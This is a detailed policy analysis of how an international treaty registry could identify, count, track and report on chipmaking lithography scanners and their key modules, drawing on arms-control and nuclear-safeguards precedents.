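Once negotiators have decided which kinds of machine to cover, they still have to define what counts as one machine. The definition isn't obvious, because makers and fabs replace almost every part of a scanner at some point in its life. About 95% of the machines ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and few of the older ones can still have all their original parts.

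### The main modules

A DUV scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen major groups, according to TNW. Seven matter most to a registry.

| Module | What it does | Who makes it | What happens to it in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Produces the light, from a laser (DUV) or a tin plasma (EUV) | Mainly Cymer and Gigaphoton for DUV | Wears out, and owners also buy stronger ones |
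| Illuminator | Shapes the beam and spreads it evenly over the mask | Zeiss, for ASML | Probably stays for years |
| Projection optics | Shrink the mask's image onto the wafer | Zeiss, for ASML; Nikon and Canon make their own | Owners rarely replace them |
| Mask stage | Moves the mask during exposure | The scanner's maker and its suppliers | Engineers repair or exchange it |
| Wafer stage | Moves the wafer under the optics | The scanner's maker and its suppliers | Engineers repair, exchange or upgrade it |
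| Frame | Holds the optics and sensors steady | The scanner's maker and its suppliers | Goes back to the maker in some upgrades |
| Control electronics | Run the machine | Many suppliers | Owners replace obsolete parts |

Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and illuminators, according to a longform.social digest of the annual report. The other modules have more complicated supply chains. For example, the Dutch firm Neways rebuilds control cabinets from several generations of ASML scanner and returns them to the field, according to its *Refurbishment of ASML lithography control units*.

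Some exchanges happen in the fab. In 2025 ASML upgraded customers' EUV scanners to match the ones it was newly shipping, which have a stronger light source, faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler. Refurbishment goes further. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, the company's engineers take an old machine apart, repair and test each module, and put the machine back together, sometimes as a different model. Circle Economy, an organisation that promotes reuse, also describes "organ donation", in which ASML takes the good modules from discontinued machines and builds them into working ones.

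Far more parts than whole machines pass through this system. ASML reused 90% of the parts returned from fabs and factories in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* (Middleton, 2023) puts the savings from reused service parts at €781 million in 2022 and lists repair centres in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China. ASML has since planned another in Beijing, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*. A registry that covered only fabs would miss any modules in these centres.

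Other companies trade in modules too. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese fabs have bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems second-hand. Independent engineers installed the parts, some of which came from machines that dealers had dismantled abroad.

The serial number on a frame may not reliably identify a scanner, even though the other modules attach to the frame, because a scanner has more than one frame and at least one of them can move to another machine. In ASML's DUV scanners, the metrology frame carries the projection lens and the sensors that track the lens, mask and wafer. In *The House of Re-use*, Calon, Platz and Quesada Ortega (2023) describe a version of this frame that came back to ASML in upgrades and fitted no other model, so ASML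 would have had to scrap 13 tons of frames a year. Their team worked out how to machine extra features into each frame so that it would fit both older and newer models. A frame marked with one scanner's number could therefore end up in a different model in another country.

### Counting the same parts three ways

Suppose a fab has two identical immersion scanners, A and B. It moves B's projection lens into A and stores A's old lens, which still works. It then buys a new lens for B. A year later it scraps A's frame and keeps the rest of A as spares.

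A treaty could count scanners by the frame's serial number or by the projection optics. It could also give each scanner a parent record, with its own registry number and links to short records for the key modules.

| After this step | By frame | By projection optics | By parent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 complete machines |
| A gets B's lens | 2 | 2 | 1 complete, 1 without a lens, 1 loose lens |
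| B gets a new lens | 2 | 3 | 2 complete, 1 loose lens |
| The fab scraps A's frame | 1 | 3 | 1 complete, 2 loose lenses |

Counting by frame is the most dangerous rule. The registry lists one machine at the end, but the fab also has two good lenses and most of the other modules for a second scanner. The fab lacks only a frame, which a good precision-engineering firm could probably make. It could then assemble a scanner from parts that had never appeared in the registry.

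Counting by optics blocks that route, because the hidden scanner would need a lens that the registry lists. But the registry then shows three machines when only one can print. Also, when the fab moves B's lens into A, B's entry and history move to A's place on the floor, which would confuse anyone trying to follow a machine through the records.

The parent record avoids both problems. Inspectors can see from it that one machine works and that two lenses should be in storage, and they can ask to see the lenses. They can also add the complete machines and loose lenses to get the same total as under the optics rule.

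The first inventory should include loose lenses as well as whole scanners, because no rule can make a lens traceable if it was never registered. People already build scanners with second-hand parts, as in the Shenzhen prototype and, reportedly, Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner. If Yuliangsheng's lenses had been registered, their numbers would have identified the machines they came from.

### What other registers chose

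Arms control negotiators faced the same question with missiles that armies store in pieces. Under both the *New START Treaty* and its 1991 predecessor, the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the first stage of such a missile counts as a missile of that type. A state with ten first stages and no upper stages therefore counts as having ten missiles. The first stage is usually the largest part, and no missile of that type can fly without one.

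Two other rules in the 1991 treaty would also suit a scanner registry. If a crew took a missile out of its launcher and kept it at the base, the missile still counted as being in the launcher until another one replaced it. A registry could leave a lens on its scanner's record while the lens was away for repair, so that routine maintenance didn't change the count. Under the treaty, a launch canister also counted as containing a missile from the time the canister left the factory until someone fired the missile or removed it for elimination. A sealed lens housing could likewise count as containing a lens, so that inspectors wouldn't have to open it and risk contaminating the glass.

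Ship numbering comes closer to the frame rule. IMO, the UN's shipping agency, introduced a permanent number for each ship in 1987, partly to prevent fraud, and made it mandatory in 1996. The number stays the same if the ship changes its name, flag, owner or type. IMO ties it to the part of the hull that encloses the machinery space, and that part determines the ship's number if a shipyard adds new sections. According to its *Ship Identification Number Scheme*, S&P Global, which manages the numbers, issues them once an order is confirmed, well before there is a hull to mark. This works because nobody moves the engine-room section from one hull to another, whereas ASML does something similar with metrology frames.

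US federal law counts a gun's frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself, and manufacturers must put the serial number on it. Barrels and most other parts need no number. Sellers began offering nearly finished receivers that buyers could complete at home without a serial number, and in 2022 the government extended its definition to cover some of them. Identifying scanners by their frames would encourage similar evasion, though finishing a scanner's frame would take a machine shop instead of a hand drill.

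The projection optics are the best equivalent of a missile's first stage. Every scanner needs them, they usually stay in place for years, and very few companies can make them, though that could change if the Chinese optics company that Huawei has invested in succeeds. Nanoimprint and electron-beam machines have no projection optics, so a treaty covering them would have to name another part, such as the stamping station or the electron column.

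### How many spares make a machine

Each loose set of projection optics should probably count as one potential machine, even if the owner has nothing to attach it to. This rule is strict because even a few spare sets could matter. If the number of spare sets equaled just 1% of the world's roughly 2,000 immersion scanners, there would be 20 sets, more than the 13 scanners that Huawei's 2026 target requires.

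The same rule would not work for light sources or wafer stages. Repair centres need a stock of them, and counting each as a machine would fill the registry with scanners that don't exist. But a state that learned to make its own lenses could use a pile of spare stages, so the treaty can't ignore them either. It could let each state hold an agreed maintenance stock and count only complete sets of the other key modules above that level. The number of potential machines among a state's spares would then be:

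potential machines = the larger of (loose projection optics) and (extra sets of other key modules)

Taking the larger number covers a state that can make either lenses or stages, but not both. A state that could make both would not need spares.

For example, take a state with 100 immersion scanners and an allowance of one spare wafer stage and one spare illuminator for every 20. It may hold five spares of each. If it has nine spare stages, seven spare illuminators and one loose lens, it is four stages and two illuminators over the allowance. That makes two extra sets, so the registry would list two potential machines. The treaty body should add up spares across the whole state, because otherwise an owner could keep the lenses at one site and the stages at another.

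Negotiators also have to decide how many modules get records. Tracking the projection optics, illuminator, wafer stage and light source is enough to make a hidden machine hard to assemble, and would require 9,400 short records for 2,350 EUV and immersion scanners. If each scanner had one of these modules replaced a year, and each report took a fifth of a day to handle, the treaty body would need 470 more staff-days a year, about 17% on top of the 2,740 estimated earlier. Numbering smaller parts would quickly add work and achieve little. Control electronics are a particularly poor choice because their design can change during a machine's life. ASML has redesigned critical electronic components for its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s, to keep them running until at least 2035.

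### A sample record

The table below is a full record for an imaginary immersion scanner, with fields inferred from the problems above.

| Field | Sample entry | Who supplies it | Who can check it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry number | 0004127 | Treaty body | Inspectors, from a plate on the base frame | Nothing by itself |
| Maker and model | ASML, NXT:1980Di | Maker | Inspectors, from the nameplate and sales records | The fab's choice of equipment |
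| Maker's serial number | M-5521 | Maker | Inspectors, from the nameplate | Roughly how many the maker has built |
| Key modules | Optics P-2071, illuminator I-1984, wafer stage W-3310, light source L-0862 | Maker or service company | Service engineers, or inspectors when the machine is open | Which modules fail, and how often |
| Owner | Company X (leasing firm) | Owner | National authority, from contracts and company records | How the fab finances its equipment |
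| Operator | Company Y | Operator | Inspectors on site | Business ties between companies |
| Site and position | Site 31, building 2, bay C7; wafer bridge to building 1 | Operator | Inspectors on site; satellites for the buildings | Layout and capacity of each line |
| Capability | 193 nm, NA 1.35, best overlay 1.6 nm, 275 wafers an hour, no upgrades | Maker, then whoever installs an upgrade | Maker; inspectors in part | Performance that competitors would like to know |
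| Status | In production | Operator | Inspectors, from a visit or usage data | How busy the fab is |
| Dates | Assembled 2017, installed 2018, registered 2028, last inspected 2029 | Maker, operator and treaty body | Shippers' and customs records | The pace of the fab's expansion |
| Seals | S-118 on the optics housing, S-119 on the base frame | Inspectors | Inspectors | Very little |
| History | 2028: stage W-3310 replaced W-2905, which went to repair centre 4 | Operator and service company | Treaty body, from the other module's record | Maintenance problems and upgrade plans |

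A scanner should keep its registry number for as long as it exists. If ASML converts it to another model, the model field should change but the number should stay the same, as a ship's number does when the ship changes type. If a refurbisher builds one scanner from the modules of three, the new machine should get a new number, and its history should list the three old ones. That way, the refurbisher doesn't have to decide which of the three old scanners still exists.

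The history field helps expose false entries because every exchange appears in at least two places. A stage that leaves one scanner has to arrive somewhere else, so a false entry needs a matching false entry, often from another company. Operators should report every exchange of a key module, including a like-for-like repair that needs no new capability report. Tom's Hardware points out that repairs and upgrades are hard to tell apart when outside engineers do the work, but this rule makes it possible to track the module without distinguishing between them.

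Module numbers are the hardest entries to verify. The optics sit deep inside the machine, and opening it for an inspector would stop production and risk contamination. Inspectors could read the number during scheduled maintenance and then seal the housing, so that later they would only have to check the seal. A cheater might still swap number plates. Every projection lens has its own pattern of tiny optical errors, which scanners can measure and which might serve as a fingerprint. But lenses age and engineers adjust them, so somebody would have to test whether the pattern stays recognisable for long enough.

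The maker of a scanner knows much more about it than the owner does. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous essay by an engineer with 30 years in lithography, describes machine data that even the fabs running the scanners cannot see. The engineer contends that a Chinese toolmaker with this data could learn how ASML improves its machines and then build its own. The engineer opposes the MATCH Act, an American bill whose Senate version would end servicing of immersion scanners in China, and so has a reason to stress how valuable the data is. Still, a registry shouldn't collect raw machine logs if it can avoid it. ASML could read the module numbers and best overlay from its own systems and report only those. If the bill became law, the registry would lose the outside company best able to report them for an estimated 350 scanners in China.

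Some American export reports already include serial numbers. BIS's *Part 743*, a part of the export regulations, covers certain high-performance computers shipped to listed destinations. By the end of the month after shipment, the exporter must report the buyer's name and address, the shipping date, and the model and serial numbers. The rule also covers equipment that enhances a computer already abroad, much as a scanner registry would have to cover a new wafer stage. For some large shipments of thermal cameras, exporters must report the serial number of every camera that has one. Part 743 requires no such report for scanners. Adding one would be a modest change, and it would give a future registry a dated starting point for each American export. These reports only describe a shipment, so somebody would still need to keep the registry entry current after delivery.

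### Two buildings that work as one fab

The site field is hard to define when a fab occupies two buildings. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, joins two of SMIC's fabs, so that for production they form one continuous cleanroom. American regulators treated them as separate. One building was on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and was working on advanced chips. The other was officially making older chips, so it could import equipment that the first could not. Patel and colleagues have no direct evidence of what crosses the bridge, but they find it hard to believe that the two buildings share nothing.

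A registry that recorded only each scanner's address or legal owner would not show which scanners a production line could use in other buildings. Suppose building 1 has 10 immersion scanners on a 7 nm line and building 2 has 15 on a 28 nm line. If wafers can move between the buildings, inspectors should base their upper limit for 7 nm production on all 25 scanners. The scanners in building 2 could contribute without being moved, and every entry in their records could still be accurate.

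The registry should define a site by where wafers can go. Buildings joined by a bridge, tunnel or shared cleanroom would count as one site with one estimate of capacity, but each scanner's record would still give its building and bay. Inspectors could confirm most of this by walking the wafers' route. An operator that wanted two separate sites could close the bridge and let inspectors seal it.

Fabs with no physical link could still exchange wafers. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin, a startup free to import most equipment, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a chipmaker on the Entity List. Fabs already carry wafers in sealed boxes, and a van could take those boxes across the street. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. Under a treaty, that would mean estimating capacity for a whole country at once. A less drastic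 rule would have each site's record name any other fab nearby or under the same control, so that inspectors could visit both on the same day and compare the wafers leaving one with the wafers arriving at the other.

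## Reporting moves, storage, restarts and machines outside production

A scanner's record goes out of date whenever someone moves the machine, sells it or stops using it. A treaty has to specify who reports the change, how soon, and whether they need approval first. It also has to define terms such as "idle". A fab manager might use that word for a scanner that could print a wafer this afternoon or for one that has spent two years in crates, and an inspector would need to check different things in each case.

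### Statuses an inspector can test

On-site inspections under the US-Soviet missile treaties mostly involved simple measurement, according to Baker. A scanner's status should be about as easy to check. The definitions below are inferred from how scanners work, not taken from a published proposal. A "product wafer" is one that carries chips for sale or use.

| Status | Meaning | What an inspector can check |
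|---|---|---|
| In assembly | The maker has begun final assembly but has not shipped the machine | Identifier, build records |
| In transit | At least one crate has left a registered site, and the last has not yet reached the next site | Crate numbers and seals, against the packing list |
| Installing | Every crate has arrived, but the machine has exposed no product wafers there | Connections, installation log, count of light pulses |
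| In production | The machine has exposed a product wafer in the last 30 days | Pulse count, process records |
| Idle | The machine is complete and connected but has exposed no product wafer for 30 days | Pulse count, seal on the opening where wafers enter |
| Stored | The owner has cut off power, water and wafer handling, and inspectors have sealed the machine | Seals, serial numbers, missing connections |
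| Non-production | The machine works, but none of its wafers leave the site as products | Wafer log, shipping records |
| Retired | The owner has stopped using the machine for good, and inspectors have confirmed that its optics are gone or disabled | The empty or disabled optics housing |

An idle scanner is slow to move but could be printing again within hours, so inspectors need to know whether it has run since their last visit. The pulse count helps them tell. An EUV source fires 50,000 pulses a second, so an hour of continuous firing adds 180 million to the count, far more than a few test shots would. The counter needs its own seal, because an owner who could reset it could hide any amount of printing.

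A stored scanner can leave on a truck, but it can't print until someone has installed it again. Inspectors mainly need to confirm that it is still there, and the time between their visits should depend on how fast a cheater could get it running elsewhere:

longest undetected run = time between checks − time to move and reinstall

Suppose moving and reinstalling an immersion scanner takes 120 days, and inspectors check it every 180 days. A cheater who takes it just after a visit could print for 60 days before the next one. Running half the time at 275 wafers an hour, the scanner could make about 198,000 exposures. At four exposures per layer, that is enough for the 12 critical layers of some 4,100 wafers, or about 120,000 working AI processors if half of those printed fail. Checks every 120 days would leave no time for undetected printing. The 120-day figure is an assumption. The makers would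 have to supply one for each model, and should base it on a rushed installation by people who don't care about the warranty.

By the same formula, visits alone don't work for idle machines. The time to reinstall an idle scanner is zero, so it could run for nearly the whole interval between visits, however short, and only the counter or the seal would show that it had run.

Nuclear safeguards have a similar distinction between closed-down and decommissioned facilities. A closed-down facility has stopped operating and has no nuclear material left, but its equipment could still be used. It becomes decommissioned only when inspectors have verified that the material is gone and that essential equipment is gone or inoperable, according to *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*. Safeguards obligations continue until then, but *Knowledge Transfer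 and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* notes that there is less to verify as operators remove material and essential equipment.

Idle and stored scanners correspond to closed-down facilities under nuclear safeguards, and a registry should keep counting them. For a scanner, the essential equipment is the projection optics. The treaty should also avoid using "decommissioned" on its own, since an owner might apply it to a machine it has written off in its accounts. The UK government has drafted amendments to its nuclear safeguards rules that replace the term with "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", defined partly by the permanent end of operations. Scher and colleagues are equally strict about AI chips, counting broken and surplus ones as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Scrapping a scanner would need a comparable procedure.

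### Deadlines in other systems

Scher and colleagues set deadlines for AI chips but not for scanners. Each member would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the first register. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips, even within a country, would need to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. In an emergency they could move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.

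New START's notification rules are still a useful model, although the treaty expired in February 2026 after the five-year extension that the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes. Like its 1991 predecessor, it required a full data update every six months and separate notification of most changes within five days. It also required advance notice of a few events. For example, a state had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, which gave the other side time to watch.

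Civil nuclear reporting is slower. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), which adds to a state's basic safeguards agreement, requires most of the first declaration within 180 days and updates once a year.

| System | First declaration | Regular update | Single events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, for AI chips | 120 days | At least every 90 days | 14 days before a transfer, with approval |
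| New START | 45 days | Every six months | Within 5 days of most changes; 48 hours before some |
| IAEA protocol | 180 days | Every year, by 15 May | Equipment exports every quarter, within 60 days of its end |

The IAEA's deadlines would be much too slow for scanners. If a company exported a listed item on 1 January, its government could wait until 30 May to report it. The agency could then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery, and that state would have another 60 days to answer. Nearly seven months could pass before the agency could compare the two states' reports, and by then a scanner might be in production. But the IAEA's rule that a state must say so when its yearly declaration has no changes is worth copying, because a missing update is then always a reason to ask why.

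The 120 days allowed for a first register of chips is more than a simple list of scanners would need. Scher and colleagues allow this long partly because chips are scattered and some have to move to new buildings, whereas scanners can stay in place and their owners know where they are. New START's 45 days should be enough to report each machine's identity, location and status. Recording the numbers on the key modules would take longer, perhaps a year or more, because inspectors would have to wait for maintenance to read some of them.

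Scher and colleagues also consider bringing in chips in stages, with data centres above 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that this might give states more chances to hide chips. A registry could start with EUV machines, since ASML already has the list, but it should have one cut-off date for all classes. Owners would then have to account for where every machine was on that date, even if the list of immersion machines arrived a month later.

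The 90-day update is a useful cross-check but shouldn't be the only report. A crated scanner can reach almost any country in 90 days. A long interval also gives cheaters an excuse. If inspectors find an unrecorded scanner in a warehouse, its owner can say that it arrived last week and will be in the next update, and inspectors can't easily prove otherwise. Under a five-day rule like New START's, that excuse would last only five days. If owners had to report moves in advance, inspectors could treat an unrecorded machine as a violation as soon as they found it.

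The 14 days' notice suits chips, which workers can load into a van. For a scanner, 14 days before shipment is too late, because engineers may have begun taking the machine apart weeks earlier, and inspectors might want to read its pulse count and seal its optics while it is still in one piece. The notice should therefore come 30 days before anyone disconnects the machine. The emergency rule could be narrower than the one for chips, since operators would not move a room-sized scanner to escape a flood. A failed part is a more likely emergency, and replacing it requires only a module report.

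### One scanner from factory to scrapyard

Suppose ASML builds an immersion scanner for a fab in South Korea. The fab stores it during a downturn, restarts it, and years later sells it to a car-chip maker in Germany. Each company reports to its national authority, which forwards the report to the treaty body. The deadlines below are for the report to reach the treaty body, so that a slow national authority can't add weeks.

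| Event | Who reports | When | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final assembly begins | ASML | Within 5 days | No |
| Sale to the Korean fab | ASML and the fab | 90 days before shipping | Yes |
| First crate leaves | ASML | 48 hours before | No |
| Last crate arrives | Korean fab | Within 2 days | No |
| First product wafer | Korean fab | Within 5 days | No |
| 30 days without a product wafer | Korean fab | Within 5 days | No |
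| Disconnection for storage | Korean fab | 30 days before | No |
| Reconnection | Korean fab | 30 days before | No, but inspectors remove the seals |
| Sale to the German company | Both companies | 90 days before shipping | Yes |
| Retirement | German company | 30 days before | Yes, for the method |

Both parties report a sale. The sender also reports the scanner's departure, and the receiver reports its arrival. A company would therefore need help from a second company, usually in another country, to make a false report. A fab that only moved a scanner to another bay on the same site would just need to give notice within five days.

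Installation is the hardest stage to monitor. The machine exposes test wafers for weeks while engineers adjust it, so the pulse count rises and a few product wafers might go through unnoticed. Inspectors could compare the count with the maker's normal range for that model. They should also ask why if installation takes unusually long, since a fab could keep a machine listed as under installation for a year to avoid reporting production.

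Inspectors have to remove the seals before a machine can restart, so they could block the restart by not coming. To prevent this, the owner should be allowed to cut the seals on camera if no inspector comes within the 30 days, and keep them for the next visit.

The earlier estimate of 2,740 staff-days for EUV and immersion scanners assumed one notification per machine every two years. These rules would produce more. ASML sold 179 of these scanners in 2025, and five notifications for each would make 895. If a tenth of the 2,350 existing machines stop and restart in a year, with two notifications each, that adds 470. If 2% change hands, with four notifications each, that adds about 190. The total is around 1,550 a year, compared with 1,175 at the old rate. At a fifth of a day each, the extra notifications would take about 75 staff-days, less than 3% of the earlier estimate.

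### Approval or notice

Scher and colleagues would require the Executive Council's consent to every transfer of chipmaking equipment, to stop a state from building up its fabs and then withdrawing from the treaty. Notification would warn other states of such a build-up, but they could do little about it if the sales were lawful, so preventing it requires a power to refuse transfers.

Review by the council would cause delays. New EUV and immersion machines would bring it three or four cases a week, not counting second-hand sales or moves between fabs. If a buyer finances a $400 million EUV scanner at 8% a year, each month of waiting costs about $2.7 million in interest, and the fab also loses the machine's output. For an $80 million immersion scanner, the interest is about $500,000 a month. A company would also have to describe its expansion plans to two governments that may be backing its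 competitors.

How much the review delays a sale depends largely on when the review starts. Fabs presumably order scanners many months ahead, so if the parties apply when they sign the contract, the review can run while ASML builds the machine and may not delay delivery at all. The 90 days in the table might be too long for second-hand sales, because the machine already exists and a struggling seller may need the money soon.

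The council's voting rule, which lets the United States and China veto each other's purchases, is a bigger problem than the timing. If blocking a sale required consensus, neither could stop the other, because no government would vote against its own fab. A technical test might avoid both outcomes. The treaty body would approve a sale within 60 days if the receiving site was registered and open to inspection, and the buyer had no unexplained discrepancies in its records. The council would hear only appeals. This is weaker than Scher and colleagues' rule, because a state that complied could still build up its fabs and then leave the treaty. If negotiators worried mainly about that, they could add a ceiling on each state's total, and the registry would show how close each state was to it.

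Storage and restarts would need only notice under this scheme, as would moves within a country, unless the new site had never been inspected. Requiring approval would interfere with ordinary fab management and prevent very little, since the state would already have the scanner.

### Machines that aren't making products

Some scanners never print chips for sale. Makers keep demonstration machines to show customers what a model can do. There are also scanners at research centres such as imec in Belgium, where chipmakers and their suppliers try out new processes. Other scanners are in storage, in workshops or in transit. Negotiators will hear good reasons to exempt each kind, but a well-documented case from arms control shows how such exemptions can weaken a treaty.

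The 1990 treaty on conventional forces capped the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that NATO and Warsaw Pact states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article III, as printed in HMSO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), left seven groups of equipment out of the count. Equipment was left out only if it was in the area "in a manner consistent with a State Party's normal practices", a vague test that each state could largely interpret for itself.

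| Left out of the count | Nearest equivalent for scanners | What the exemption would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in manufacture or factory testing | Machines at the maker | A maker could build up a stock "in testing" |
| Equipment used only for research | Prototypes, demonstration and research machines | A state could call a production line a pilot line |
| Historical collections | Museum pieces | Little, if the optics are gone |
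| Decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal | Retired machines | An owner could keep working machines "awaiting disposal" |
| Equipment awaiting or under refurbishment for export | Machines with refurbishers and dealers | A dealer could hold machines for years |
| Certain vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces | Machines belonging to a ministry or the armed forces | A state could hide machines by changing their owner |
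| Equipment crossing the area within seven days | Machines in transit | A shipment could stop on the way |

The second-to-last row resembles the dispute over the Soviet Union's declaration of its forces, which left out equipment belonging to naval infantry, coastal defence and other units outside the regular army. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American account of the settlement, puts the omitted equipment at over 6,000 items at first and nearly 5,500 after a correction. Moscow argued that the counting rules didn't cover such units, but the other 21 signatories found no basis for this in the treaty. In February 1991 the American secretary of state announced that the president would not send the treaty to the Senate, according to *Over my dead body!*, a history of the dispute.

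The two sides settled in June without agreeing on what Article III meant. The Soviet Union accepted caps on the equipment in these units and promised extra cuts of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces to offset what its naval infantry and coastal defence forces held. Those two forces also became subject to challenge inspections. The signatories had lost seven months arguing about which organisation owned the equipment. A scanner registry should therefore have no exemptions based on ownership. A scanner in a defence laboratory can print the same chips as one at TSMC, and inspectors could use special procedures at the laboratory to protect secrets.

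Exemptions based on a machine's status, such as being in assembly or decommissioned, are also risky because there are so few machines. If ASML's new machines spend three months in final assembly and testing, about 12 EUV and 33 immersion scanners are in its factories at any time, and 13 immersion scanners would be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target. The conventional forces treaty let each state leave up to 250 decommissioned items uncounted, or 1% of its holdings if that was more. If the world has 2,350 EUV and immersion scanners, 250 would be over a tenth of them.

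The simplest rule is to keep every complete scanner in the registry whatever its status, and let its status affect only which reports and checks apply. Article III still required reports on some exempt equipment. A state that reported unusually high numbers in more than two successive yearly exchanges had to explain them if asked. Applied to scanners, the same rule would leave a machine unexplained for over two years.

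Demonstration machines are less of a risk than they seem because they would be hard to use for chip production. A customer could bring product wafers to the maker's demonstration hall, but chips need etching and other work between exposures. Unless the hall had the equipment for that work, someone would have to carry the wafers back and forth dozens of times. A demonstration machine is more likely to be sold without anyone updating its record, and the ordinary transfer rules cover that.

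Research machines need a firmer limit because a research centre may have most of the other chipmaking tools. An immersion scanner running only a tenth of the year could still expose the critical layers of about 5,000 wafers. A cap on hours would interfere with real research and still allow a lot of printing. A better test would be whether finished processors leave the building for use elsewhere. If they do, the machine is in production and the full rules apply. Research centres also exchange test wafers with partners, so they would have to log those shipments.

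Whole machines in reserve should count towards a state's total, as stored weapons did under the 1990 treaty. That treaty required a fence around each permanent storage site, with no more than three gates for equipment, and 42 days' notice before most removals. Limiting exits would help with scanners too, because if only one door is wide enough for the crates, one camera can cover it. The treaty also let states remove up to 10 items of each type for maintenance without notice, which would be too many for scanners. Loose modules in the same store would have their own records.

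Machines are hard to track in transit because they travel in pieces. An EUV scanner fills 40 containers and may arrive over several days on different aircraft, so a cheater could divert the container with the optics and report that the rest had arrived. The receiver should confirm every crate by number. The seven-day limit for equipment crossing the treaty area would be too short for a shipment that customs might delay. New START allowed 30 days for a missile in transit between facilities, which is more realistic.

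A location sensor fixed to the crate containing the optics could report its position along the route, and a simpler sensor inside a fab could record whether anyone had moved the machine. Satellite signals are weak indoors, and a cheater could remove either sensor and leave it behind, so both would need seals and neither could replace a visit.

Each of these machines should also have a named custodian, meaning a company and a responsible manager who must present the machine on request. Custody would pass only when the next custodian signs for the machine. The limits below are starting points for negotiation.

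| Machine | Custodian | Time limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In assembly or testing | Maker | 12 months from final assembly | Sealed and treated as stored |
| Demonstration | Maker, even while customers use it | 2 years | Inspection, then renewal |
| Research | The centre that runs it, whoever owns it | 3 years | Inspection, then renewal |
| Whole machine in reserve | Owner | 1 year | Owner explains the need, then renewal |
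| In transit | Sender, until the receiver signs for the last crate | 30 days, with one extension | Treated as a missing machine |
| With a refurbisher or dealer | Refurbisher or dealer | 12 months | Sealed and treated as stored |

Refurbishers and dealers would probably find this hardest. The 1990 treaty set no time limit for equipment awaiting export, and kept most of it away from declared sites so that inspectors wouldn't confuse it with the equipment they were counting. A scanner registry would instead need every workshop and warehouse to be declared. A dealer who can't find a buyer within 12 months could keep the machine, but inspectors would seal it and check it every few months, like any other stored scanner.

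## How well states have reported to past registers

A scanner registry would need states to declare every machine at the start and keep reporting for decades. Governments have made similar promises about weapons, chemicals, laboratories and electrical equipment, and have kept some much better than others.

| System | What states report | Binding in law? | Inspectors? | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
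| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Yearly arms imports and exports | No | No | 72 of 193 UN members for 2025 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Yearly arms imports and exports | Yes | No | 70 of 115 states for 2025 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, vaccine plants, past weapons work | No | No | 113 of about 190 states in 2024 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and civilian chemical plants | Yes | Yes | Nearly all of 193 states |
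| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | Yes | Yes | Both parties |
| New START | American and Russian long-range missiles and bombers | Yes | Yes | Both parties, until 2023 |
| Conventional forces treaty | Tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe | Yes | Yes | Nearly all, until Russia stopped in 2007 |
| Stockholm Convention | Equipment containing PCBs, a toxic insulating fluid | Yes | No | Patchy, often from incomplete inventories |

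### Two registers that ask for the same data

Since the early 1990s the UN has invited every member to report its yearly imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, such as tanks and warships. It later added small arms. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to report almost the same information. Nobody inspects the weapons under either system, so comparing the two is a fairly good test of how a legal duty affects reporting.

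| Year covered | States reporting to the UN Register | Reports received under the Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | not yet in force |
| 2015 | 55 | 53 of 61 due (87%) |
| 2017 | 48 | 67 of 89 (75%) |
| 2020 | 41 | 79 of 105 (75%) |
| 2022 | 79 | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| 2023 | 72 | 81 of 112 (72%) |
| 2024 | 76 | 78 of 113 (69%) |
| 2025 | 72 | 70 of 115 (61%) |

The treaty figures, and the register's figures from 2022 on, come from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat. The register's earlier figures come from two papers by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade: *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) and *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman). These earlier figures leave out reports that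 arrived after SIPRI's counts.

At the first count after each year, the treaty's reporting rate was 72% for 2015 and 54% for 2017, and it has stayed between 54% and 64% since. The rate seems to fall steadily when late reports are included, but states have had longer to file those for the older years.

Comparing the same states under both systems helps isolate the effect of the legal duty. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) required 89 states to report for 2017. By March 2019, 61% of them had done so, but only 40% had reported to the UN Register, according to Wezeman. For 2024 the figures were 64% and 55%, according to Stohl and Bramlett's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025). The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 9, probably in large part because the ATT form has had a box since 2021 that lets the UN reuse the report for its own register. Training workshops run by UN staff may also have helped.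 Still, the smaller gap suggests that a national authority should fill in as much of a scanner's record as it can from export licences and other forms that companies already file.

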